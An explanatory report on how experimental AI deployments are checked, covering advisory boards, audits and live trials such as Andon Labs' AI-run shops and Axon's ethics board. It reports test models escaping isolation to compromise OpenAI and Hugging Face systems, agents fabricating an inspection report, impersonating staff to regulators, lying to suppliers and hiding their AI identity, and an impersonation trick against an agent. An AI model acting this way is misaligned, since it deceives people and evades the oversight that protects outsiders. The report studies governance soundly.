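# Safety advisory boards and pre-launch audits for experimental AI deployments: what they check and how independent they are

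## What experimental deployments, safety boards and audits are

An experimental deployment is the use of an AI system in the real world while its developer is still finding out how it behaves there. Examples include driverless cars on public roads and Andon Market, a shop managed by an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a payment card or a robot. Companies differ in who checks such a system before launch. Some rely on their own staff. Others consult outside experts, give a committee of directors the authority to delay a release, hire an auditor, or submit the system to a government test. The names for these arrangements overlap, and two companies' "safety boards" may have quite different powers.

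### What makes a deployment experimental

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little operational experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, met this definition, but a new bridge of a known design does not. A technology can be experimental with respect to some of its effects and not others. After fifty years of nuclear power, engineers know much about running reactors but very little about storing waste for 10,000 years. By the same reasoning, a language model that has answered millions of questions becomes experimental again when someone gives it access to a bank account.

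More testing beforehand helps only up to a point. Van de Poel starts from David Collingridge's "control dilemma": while a technology is young and easy to change, its effects are unknown, and by the time they are known, society has often come to depend on it. He proposes introducing the technology gradually and watching what happens, under sixteen conditions. The first is that developers have exhausted other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests. Others include the ability and willingness to stop, growth in deliberate steps, and compensation for irreversible harm.

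The stakes for AI rise with its physical and economic reach, meaning its ability to move machines, direct people, spend money, sign contracts or enter other parties' computer systems. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent with reach acts on its own errors, which may result in a wasted payment, an injury or a deleted database. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how often a human has to approve a step. The two can vary separately, so an agent may have access to a large account but need a signature for every payment, or have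 a free hand with very little money. IMDA also asks companies to consider whether an action is reversible. For example, a refund can correct a mistaken purchase, but it can't undo an injury.

A wide deployment also affects people who never agreed to take part, such as a cyclist riding beside a driverless taxi, who has accepted no terms, unlike the passenger. Medical research deals with this through informed consent, but van de Poel doubts that the principle carries over to technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone a new technology affects, and if it were possible, each of them could veto it, however much it benefited everyone else. Because the risks are unknown, the information a rational person would want before consenting may not exist either. In place of individual consent, he asks for approval by "democratically legitimized bodies" and a right for those affected to know about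 the experiment, influence it and withdraw. An ethics committee does the corresponding job in clinical research. A company's directors or its hired auditor can hardly claim democratic legitimacy, however competent they are, and this is one argument for involving governments in the checking.

### Safety and security

Safety is about harm that the system itself does, such as a robot that runs over a foot or an agent that orders a thousand unwanted lamps. Security is about harm caused by attackers or by the system's escape from a test environment. Published definitions differ slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts malicious misuse under safety and reserves security for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Escape is a borderline case because the system's own conduct causes it, but the defences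 against it are security measures: sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can affect), network barriers and monitoring.

A case from July 2026 shows why the border between testing and launch matters. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with safeguards deliberately reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The test harmed an outside company before any launch, so a check that began only when a product was ready for release would have come too late.

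### Boards, committees, evaluations and audits

A safety advisory board is a group of outside experts who review a company's safety work and give advice. The company may ignore that advice, and the board has no power to stop a launch. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes several jobs such a group could do, including advising the directors, reviewing planned releases, commissioning an outside audit and serving as a contact for whistleblowers. The paper's term "ethics board" is broader than "advisory board" and covers both Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leadership, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram are binding. The paper notes that when a board can only advise, much depends on whether the directors already take risks seriously.

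An oversight committee is a committee of directors with formal authority over safety decisions, including the power to delay a release. Management has to comply with its decisions. Its members are closer to the company than outside advisers are, since they share responsibility for running it. A body's name is not a reliable sign of its type. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about its models and that a Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. The group consists of OpenAI's own staff, so it is not an advisory board in the sense above. The committee belongs to the board of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

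Either kind of body may ask for an evaluation or an audit. An evaluation is a test of what a model or agent can do or tends to do. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The testers may be the developer's own staff, an outside organisation or a government institute. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, distinguishes between capability evaluations, which measure performance on set tasks, propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, and agentic evaluations, which follow an agent through long tasks with tools. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail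 or misbehave.

An evaluation produces scores and records of behaviour, but it does not oblige the developer to act on them. NPR reports that a developer who sees a worrying result may add safeguards, disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. The developer may also go ahead with the release.

A pre-launch audit is an examination before release, by someone outside the development team, of whether a system and its operator meet stated criteria. It is broader than an evaluation and judges results against those criteria. An evaluation might show that a robot stops for a pedestrian in 98 trials out of 100. An auditor would ask whether 98 is enough under the applicable standard, whether the trials resembled a real street, and whether the company repeats them after every software update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers frontier AI, defined as general-purpose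 systems no more than a year behind the best. It divides the auditor's work into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit justifies.

The auditor produces a report with conclusions, reasons and recommendations. The company has to act on the report only if something else requires it to, such as a law, a contract, an insurer's terms or the company's own rules. Sometimes the company gives the auditor a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The auditor can then look for weak steps in that argument instead of building one from scratch.

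Researchers disagree on what "audit" means. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, applies the word to any formalised evaluation of a model or system by an organisation. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for the examination of the technology and prefers "assurance" for work that also covers the process behind it, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a literature review, uses the word most strictly, requiring an independent auditor, a standard, and a view of the whole system. Most of the audits it reviewed had no external, independent auditor, and over 66 per cent were concepts or proposals. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that its system has been "audited" unless they know who did the audit and what standard they used.

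### What a full check could cover

An invented example illustrates the range of possible checks. A company plans to put twenty delivery robots on the pavements of one town. An AI agent plans the routes, steers the robots and talks to customers. It also has a payment account, which it uses to buy groceries, issue refunds and hire a local courier when a robot gets stuck. The agent can therefore move machines, spend money and direct people.

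| Subject of the check | What a checker would want to know about the robots |
|---|---|
| The model | How often does it misjudge a kerb, a child or a customer's request? |
| Tools and permissions | Which accounts and devices can the agent use, and can it widen its own access? |
| Spending and motion limits | Does the bank enforce the daily cap, or does the cap exist only in the agent's instructions? Does a separate controller limit speed? |
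| Monitoring and shutdown | Who is watching, how fast can they stop one robot or all twenty, and what does a robot do when it loses its signal? |
| Security against intruders | Could a stranger redirect a robot with a false sign, or drain the account through a message in an order form? |
| Staff competence | How many robots does one remote operator supervise, and has that operator practised an emergency? |
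| Incident plans | Who calls an ambulance, keeps the records, tells the authorities and compensates the injured? |
| Effects on bystanders | Can a wheelchair user get past a stalled robot, and to whom can they complain? |

In the third row, a cap that the bank enforces holds whatever the model does, but a cap in the agent's instructions holds only as long as the agent follows them. A checker who read the instructions but not the bank's settings could easily miss the difference.

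Few checks cover all eight subjects. A partial check can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one component as if it were the whole. For example, a good score for the model is little evidence of how well a tired operator with forty screens will do. Their proposal covers companies that develop frontier models, but not those that only build on them. If the robot company rents its model from a frontier developer, it needs a check of its own deployment as well as an audit of the developer. Both go out of date as the software and its uses change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

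### Five questions for every arrangement

Four questions show how independent a checker is of the company it examines: who selects it, who pays it, what it can see, and who may publish its findings. A fifth question, who can stop the launch, is about power, which often doesn't accompany independence. Outside advisers may be quite independent of a company but unable to stop a launch, while the company's directors can stop one but are insiders.

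In the example, suppose the company's head of operations asks three testing firms for quotes and picks one. The firm would like next year's contract too, which gives it a reason to please the company. The company pays a fixed fee, which is better than one that depends on a favourable result. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of AI models, accepts money from developers for some of its assessments, discloses it, and refuses any funding contingent on the findings.

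The testers get two robots in an empty car park and a payment account with play money. They do not get records of near misses from earlier trials and may not speak to the remote operators. Such restrictions are common even in close partnerships. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a programme of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company for months with access to internal systems and staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one assessor, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list, and a critic of the programme said that no assessor could read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

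The robot company's contract also gives it final approval of the published report. SecureBio, by contrast, lets a developer mark confidential business information for removal but not cut unfavourable results. The robot company's head of operations, who chose the testers, also decides when the robots go out.

Now suppose that the town council picks the testing firm and the company pays it through the council. The testers see the near misses and interview the operators, the report is published with only trade secrets removed, and the company's permit depends on it. Even with the same robots and equally skilled testers, a resident would have much better reason to believe the result. But the firm could still miss a dangerous fault, because independence removes a motive to ignore faults but doesn't fix a badly designed test.

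Few real arrangements are as clear-cut as either version. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that independence should be graded, whereas professional codes treat it as yes or no. The paper also raises a problem that can exist without financial or personal ties. If the testing firm reads the robots' records with the same AI model the company uses to steer them, both may miss the same mistake.

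There are six broad views on who should check experimental AI deployments. The first is that developers should do it themselves, learning from small live trials. The second adds outside advisers without a veto, and the third relies on a committee of directors that can delay a launch. The fourth favours certification, which requires vehicles, robots and agents to meet written standards, in some cases with an insurer carrying part of the risk. The fifth favours specialist auditors with inside access. The sixth is that governments should do the checking, through their own tests or compulsory audits.

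## The case for small live trials run by the developer

Some developers think the best check of an experimental system is a small live trial with a limited budget, close monitoring and public reporting of failures. They also use simulations, but a simulated customer does only what its programmer thought of, and a developer who has never dealt with real customers may not know to test how the system handles people who haggle, lie or impersonate staff.

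Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, holds this view most openly. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded it in late 2023, and its main business, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, is testing models for frontier AI companies before release. In its best-known test, Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and the simulation is repeated hundreds of times. The company also puts agents in charge of real businesses. Its *Safety Report* (2025) justifies this by arguing that safe AI systems need "grounding in real-world data" and that deploying agents step by step can expose problems before they cause widespread harm. The founders also expect AI managers to arrive regardless of what Andon Labs does. In a blog post quoted in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), they wrote that they would "rather be the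 ones running it first while monitoring every interaction".

### Project Vend

The first live trial took place in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 spent about a month running a shop with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs, which restocked the shop, played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The trial therefore had real customers, but no outside supplier had to deal with the agent's mistakes.

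The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave one away, and let customers talk it into discounts. For a time it told people to pay into a Venmo account it had invented. When an employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would drop discount codes, but it brought them back within days. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

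On 31 March the agent described a conversation with "Sarah," a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic thought that better instructions and business tools would fix many of the commercial mistakes. But it could not say what had triggered this episode, so the trial revealed the failure without showing how to prevent it.

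By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. In one deployment, two agents handled daily operations under a third that acted as chief executive. The operations agents never tried to overrule it, but the agents' messages to each other grew increasingly grandiose. When staff were slow to handle some refunds, the chief executive agent wrote long passages about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created a string of useless tasks.

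Petersson said that performance then improved so much that, six months after its launch, the machine at Anthropic had become "a bit boring", as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). However, *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated one of his machines into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break another of his agents, Vendo. It rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery, but it lost track of several orders and wrongly recorded that it had obtained items.

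### What the human reviewers caught

At the vending machines, Andon Labs' staff read almost every customer conversation, and other language models scan the agents' output for misbehaviour. A person also has to approve each purchase. The *Safety Report* describes two actions that human review stopped. Slack at first showed the agents only a user's name, so someone created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a human had to place it. A reviewer also stopped an email in which an agent asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms to a vending business. Andon Labs admits that better foresight would easily have prevented the MacBook trick, but says it is difficult to find every such flaw before deployment.

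These incidents seem to conflict with the slogan on the company's Y Combinator profile page, *Andon Labs*, which reads "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." The slogan may be a forecast, since seven machines already produced more text than the staff could read and a thousand shops would produce far more. Andon Labs still plans to keep a person in charge of high-stakes actions until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand such tricks.

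In another incident, an Andon Labs employee asked a vending agent for its latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent invented a link and claimed in a summary that all systems were within specification and there were no fire hazards. An auditor who relied on the agent for paperwork would have had a record of a passed inspection that never took place.

### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

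By 2026 the founders thought vending machines had become too easy for the best models. "Thus, we decided to make it harder," they wrote in a launch post that appears in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. They signed a three-year lease on a shop in the city's Cow Hollow district, at $7,500 a month, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, and has internet access, email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. They told Luna to open a store and make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The budget limits the agent's spending, but the company could lose more than that, since the rent alone comes to $270,000 over the full lease.

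Luna interviewed applicants by phone and did not always tell them at the start that it was an AI. One employee told Sources that Luna said so only towards the end of the call, which she found jarring. Another applicant apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face, and Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

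Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so a bad decision by the agent, Luna, cannot by itself make anyone lose their wages. It can still change their working day. Claw Times, relaying NBC News, reports that Luna saw an employee on a security camera using a phone during a slow hour and then tightened the rules on phones. Petersson said it felt "dystopian", but an employee told Pirate Wires it was the easiest job he had ever had.

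In August 2026 the shop dismissed a worker for the first time, and newspapers reported that an AI had fired a human. The conversation logs show that humans were more involved than those reports suggested. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Two months earlier, Petersson had described these businesses to *Fortune* as having no human decision-makers. In practice, the trial tests an agent with support from a safety company's attentive staff, which an ordinary shopkeeper who bought the same agent would not have.

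As of August, the shop had made sales but no profit. It lost roughly $13,000 in its first weeks, according to bzh.life, and Luna estimated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely.

The company's second business, a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini, opened in mid-April 2026. By May it had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, according to Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026). The spending included 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. In Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the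 model's limited context window (the amount of text it can process at once), because the agent has no memory of an old order once it drops out of the window. In November the café was still unprofitable. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and the model's fees matched or exceeded revenue on many days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

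As Lichtenberg reported, Lukas Petersson told *Fortune*'s editorial director, Kristin Stoller, that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. This is the nearest thing to an outside check in the company's record, but his account leaves out what the inspectors examined. B1 TV's *În Stockholm a apărut prima cafenea administrată de AI*, a Romanian report based on Agence France-Presse, describes an agent that messaged staff at all hours of the night and ignored requests for leave. A labour inspection would cover working conditions but would not normally test whether an agent tells the truth to suppliers or officials. During its first two weeks, the Stockholm agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

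Andon Labs has disclosed its monitoring models, manual reading, human approval of purchases and a selection of failures. Its *Safety Report*, published about seven months before the shop opened, names no outside board, ethics review or audit. In the launch post passages quoted by Observer and a Hacker News thread, the company promises monitoring, guaranteed pay and legal protection for staff but does not mention outside review. In the post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent Luna wrote that it takes problems it cannot solve to "the Board", but it did not identify the members. The term is weak evidence of outside oversight, since one vending agent set up its own board of directors and made a customer the chairman. An outside review may have taken place unannounced, in which case the public cannot compare its findings with the company's own.

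### Robots in people's homes

Tau Robotics is running a similar trial with machines that can hurt people. In 2026 it began offering San Francisco residents a humanoid robot cleaner for $30 an hour, in an invitation-only pilot open to 1,000 households. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that technicians in virtual-reality goggles supervise the robots remotely, see through their cameras and take over when one gets stuck. If something goes wrong, they can also switch the robot to a safety mode that makes it lie down on the floor. Alexander Koch, the company's chief executive, said of the robot's abilities that "we are not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are".

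Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that such robots are heavy, can fall over, and may thrash and hit someone as they try to get up. Their grippers can pinch, and he would not want one near a child. The safety mode helps only if a technician reacts in time, and it does nothing for someone the robot has already fallen on.

A small trial is also unlikely to reveal rare harms. If a robot injures someone once in every 10,000 cleanings, a pilot of 1,000 cleanings has about a 90 per cent chance of ending without an injury. Tau hopes to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027, when the same injury rate would mean about one injury every ten weeks. It also plans to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029, so a good record from the pilot would not show that the robots are safe without that safeguard.

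### Who bears the risk

A small trial limits the total loss, but the loss may still fall on people who did not choose to take part. In Project Vend, it fell mostly on Anthropic, whose employees knew they were dealing with an experiment. The café's mistakes affected more people outside the experiment. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police had to send it back. When it made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". The programmer Willison (2026) considers it unethical to take up the time of police and suppliers who had not opted in, and he wants a human operator to approve any outgoing action that affects other people.

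Under Willison's rule, a trial would no longer show what an agent does when left alone, but the developer can still learn what the agent tries to do. When the reviewer stopped the email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Andon Labs still learned what its agent would have sent, and nobody at the institute had to read it. The method is inadequate only when the developer needs to see how an outsider responds and what the agent does next. In those cases, the company could ask a few suppliers to take part and pay them for their time.

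Live trials also put customers and other people at risk. In InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026), an academic at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asks who would be to blame if a customer of the AI-run café got food poisoning. At Tau, the person who books the robot accepts the risk, but a visiting child does not, and the cameras may record a flatmate's bills as well as the customer's. Van de Poel asked whether such people know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. The shop's workers can resign, and a supplier can stop answering emails. But a job applicant who learns at the end of the interview that the interviewer is an AI has had little chance to withdraw, and the police cannot easily refuse to process a permit.

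Developers argue that businesses will deploy such agents anyway, and that publishing failures now will help everyone avoid worse ones later. This argument has some merit. Any company that connects an agent to Slack can learn from the MacBook incident not to rely on display names. Andon Labs also publishes results that embarrass its partners. It reported that Claude models, in simulated vending businesses, lied to suppliers and fixed prices with rivals far more often than other leading models did. Petersson told Sources that Anthropic took this seriously and wanted to fix it. However, that finding, arguably the most serious of all, came from a simulation and harmed no outsiders. The live trials revealed other problems, such as the late disclosure in job interviews and the night-time messages to staff. Live trials are a useful addition to simulation, but the record does not support replacing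 simulation with them.

The developer also decides how much its published failures reveal. The *Safety Report* gives examples of fabrication but no rates, so readers learn that an agent may forge an inspection report but not how often. The company chooses the examples, and its interest in publicity affects which ones are attractive to publish. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing, which is too dismissive of a company that has published this much. Still, a shelf of unwanted napkins amuses people and advertises the experiment, whereas an injury in a customer's kitchen would do neither. Tau uses its robots' recordings to train its own AI, and CBS News mentions no plan to publish the failures. If Tau doesn't publish them, only the company will learn from the risks that households bear.

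## The case for outside advisers without a veto

A developer that runs its own trials also decides alone what the results mean. The smallest change is to add a safety advisory board that the company consults but does not have to obey.

Supporters argue that few executives would let outsiders stop a product, but that executives can be open with advisers who leave the final decision to them. They can show the advisers confidential work, and the advisers can tell them bluntly what employees might hesitate to say. Specialists in aviation, medicine or insurance also know how accidents happen in older industries, which a young robotics company has had little chance to learn.

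Advisers can also get involved before a product is built. Nine former advisers to Axon, the American maker of Taser electric-shock weapons and police body cameras, described this benefit in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They had seen what police technology companies were selling and "what they are thinking about producing in the future". Seeing plans this early lets advisers question the idea itself, whereas an auditor who arrives shortly before launch can ask for changes to the product.

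### The self-driving boards

In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the backup driver at the wheel had been distracted by her mobile device and that Uber's lax safety programme had contributed to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash Prompts Call for Tighter Oversight* (2019). VentureBeat reported that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking to make erratic behaviour less likely.

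Uber commissioned a review from the law firm LeClairRyan, which worked with a former NTSB chairman, Christopher Hart. The reviewers pointed Uber to the safety systems of aviation, nuclear energy and shipping, according to The Global Legal Post's *Lawyers report on Uber self-driving safety issues*. They also recommended an independent board to examine the self-driving unit's policies and procedures. Quoting James Reason, an expert on human error, they warned that no safety culture arrives ready-made after "the organizational equivalent of a near-death experience", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018).

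In October 2019, a year after the review, Uber named six advisers to a board chaired by George Snyder, who ran an aviation safety firm. The other members were a former Boeing test pilot, a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the president of a transport technology association, a robotics lecturer from Duke University and Jeffrey Runge, a former head of the federal car-safety regulator. The board was to meet every quarter to review the unit's policies, point out risks and suggest changes, but its remit did not include the power to keep a car off the road. Uber had already resumed self-driving tests in Pittsburgh in late 2018, so the board was formed too late to advise on the restart.

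Gardner Business Media's *Uber Forms Robo-Taxi Board* reported that the board would "oversee" the self-driving unit, which overstated its powers. Uber also cited the board when it lobbied Congress. In February 2020, the day before a hearing on self-driving cars, Uber (2020) wrote to the subcommittee's leaders to ask for legislation that included exemptions for testing and deployment. Its letter listed the board among the reforms it had made since the crash, but mentioned no advice from the board. That December, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. At one meeting a quarter, the advisers would have met about five times by then. Uber's current Safety Advisory Board is a separate group, which Jeh Johnson, a former US homeland security secretary, has chaired since 2018, according to Uber's *Safety Advisory Board*.

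When Aurora set up its own board in June 2021, it appointed all six advisers from Uber's self-driving unit, which no longer existed. Karen Rasmussen, a trucking safety specialist, was the board's newest member that October, according to a press release from Aurora (2021). In *Our updated safety report and first-ever Safety Advisory Board*, Nat Beuse (2021), Aurora's chief safety officer, asked the members for an outside perspective on the company's approach and feedback on how it managed risk. Beuse had previously been head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, according to *Nathaniel “Nat” Beuse*, a profile from MADD, a charity that campaigns against drunk driving. Aurora therefore got its outside perspective from people he probably already knew, and familiarity can make advisers either franker or gentler.

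The latest public account of this board is in Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), which the company issued just before its trucks began commercial driverless trips. By then the board was meeting monthly and had ridden in Aurora's vehicles several times. Four of its five members had come from Uber's board. The chief executive, Chris Urmson, was ultimately accountable for safety, supported by a Safety Review Board made up of Aurora's own senior managers. The pages on the outside advisers give their names and careers but none of their recommendations.

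At about the same time, the truck maker PACCAR asked Aurora to put an observer in the front seat. Urmson replied that safety did not require one, but he agreed "after much consideration" because PACCAR was a longtime partner, according to Tech.co's *Driverless Truck Company Aurora Adds Humans to Driver Seats*. The observer does not drive, and Aurora had already covered more than 6,000 driverless miles, according to the company's *Updating our driverless operations*. Aurora needs trucks, so it has reason to grant a truck maker's request even when it disagrees. Nobody outside the company knows whether the advisers had a view on the observer, or whether Urmson would have deferred to them.

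Argo AI, a third developer, announced a five-member council in August 2022. None of its members had served at Uber or Aurora, but they had similar careers, and included a former chairman of the NTSB, a former head of the federal trucking regulator and a former assistant director of the FBI. According to Choi, in *Argo AI Establishes Safety Advisory Council*, they were to advise on matters ranging from the company's safety culture to the responsible launch of driverless services, and on winning public acceptance. Argo had already begun driverless operations in Miami and Austin, so this council, like Uber's, was formed after the decision it might have helped with most. The company closed that October.

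Aurora's board is the only one of the three that may still be meeting in 2026. None seems to have published its advice.

### Google's nine-day council

In March 2019 Google appointed eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google hoped the council would help it avoid press scandals and employee protests, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, promised four meetings that year and planned a public report on the discussions.

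Within a week, one member had withdrawn and Google's employees had petitioned against another, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. The member who withdrew, privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, said he did not believe the council was the "right forum", Mobile World Live reported. On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google added a note to its announcement saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it.

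The dispute was about the council's members, whom Google alone had chosen. People agree much less on who should speak for the public about facial recognition than on who is qualified to judge a braking system. This disagreement matters because advisers with no formal power depend on other people's respect. The council collapsed before it had given any known advice, so its failure doesn't show whether Google would have listened.

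### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon's AI Ethics Board lasted several years and left a much fuller record. Its twelve members included academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. Nine members and the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that had staffed the board, later described the board's deliberations in *Axon’s Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023).

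The board spent more than a year on the proposal. It concentrated on the use it found most persuasive, against an armed person whom officers could not safely approach. A handheld Taser of the time reached 25 feet at most, so police in that position often turned to their guns. The board then designed the safest pilot it could think of:

- A human would decide on every shot, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the law and with police policy.
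- Any AI that helped to aim it would first have to pass a public, independent audit for racial and other bias.
- A police force would need approval from its legislature, and Axon would disable the weapon if the force misused it.

Members also wanted to know whether Tasers reduce violence, and Axon agreed to pay for a review of the research. Only three studies examined cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10 per cent after officers received Tasers, and use of firearms did not fall. Incidents declined after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23 per cent more often on shifts where some of them carried Tasers, but the more aggressive officers may have signed up for the weapon first.

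In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. The four members in favour pointed out that American police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards good enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority accepted that Axon was willing to build the safeguards but doubted that the police would keep to them. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality, and many officers who lose their jobs for misconduct find work at another agency. People who knew policing could identify these problems, but a test of the drone's aim would not have revealed them, which is a good argument for having such advisers.

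On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for a new purpose, stopping school shooters. A gunman had killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, on 24 May, and Axon proposed remotely operated drones that could incapacitate such an attacker in under 60 seconds. It planned a proof of concept for 2023 and a full system for 2024, according to Police Magazine. The board had never evaluated drones in schools, and Axon told it of the plan only shortly before the announcement. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the board's former chair, Barry Friedman, "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board first, as its operating principles required. Members also thought the idea impractical. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and Axon later suggested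 that a school would need openings in all its doors to let the drones through.

Nine of the twelve members resigned. One of them, Miles Brundage, was later lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal for outside audits with four levels of assurance. News of the resignations came out before Smith announced a pause on Sunday 5 June, according to Al Arabiya English's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022), and the members published their joint statement the next day. This order suggests that the resignations helped bring about the pause. But Smith attributed it to "feedback" in general, and there was a lot of it. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked both the board and the people who had protested on social media.

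Smith now called the school drone "an idea, not a product", in a statement published by Government Fleet. But by January 2023, Friedman and colleagues reported, he was talking to teachers, policymakers and the public to win acceptance for armed drones. That July, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can distract people with a bang as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. In September, Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone in research and development but had nothing for sale. It is unclear whether Axon has built one since, but its business in other drones has grown. In November 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) reported a $1.2 billion deal covering the United States and Canada.

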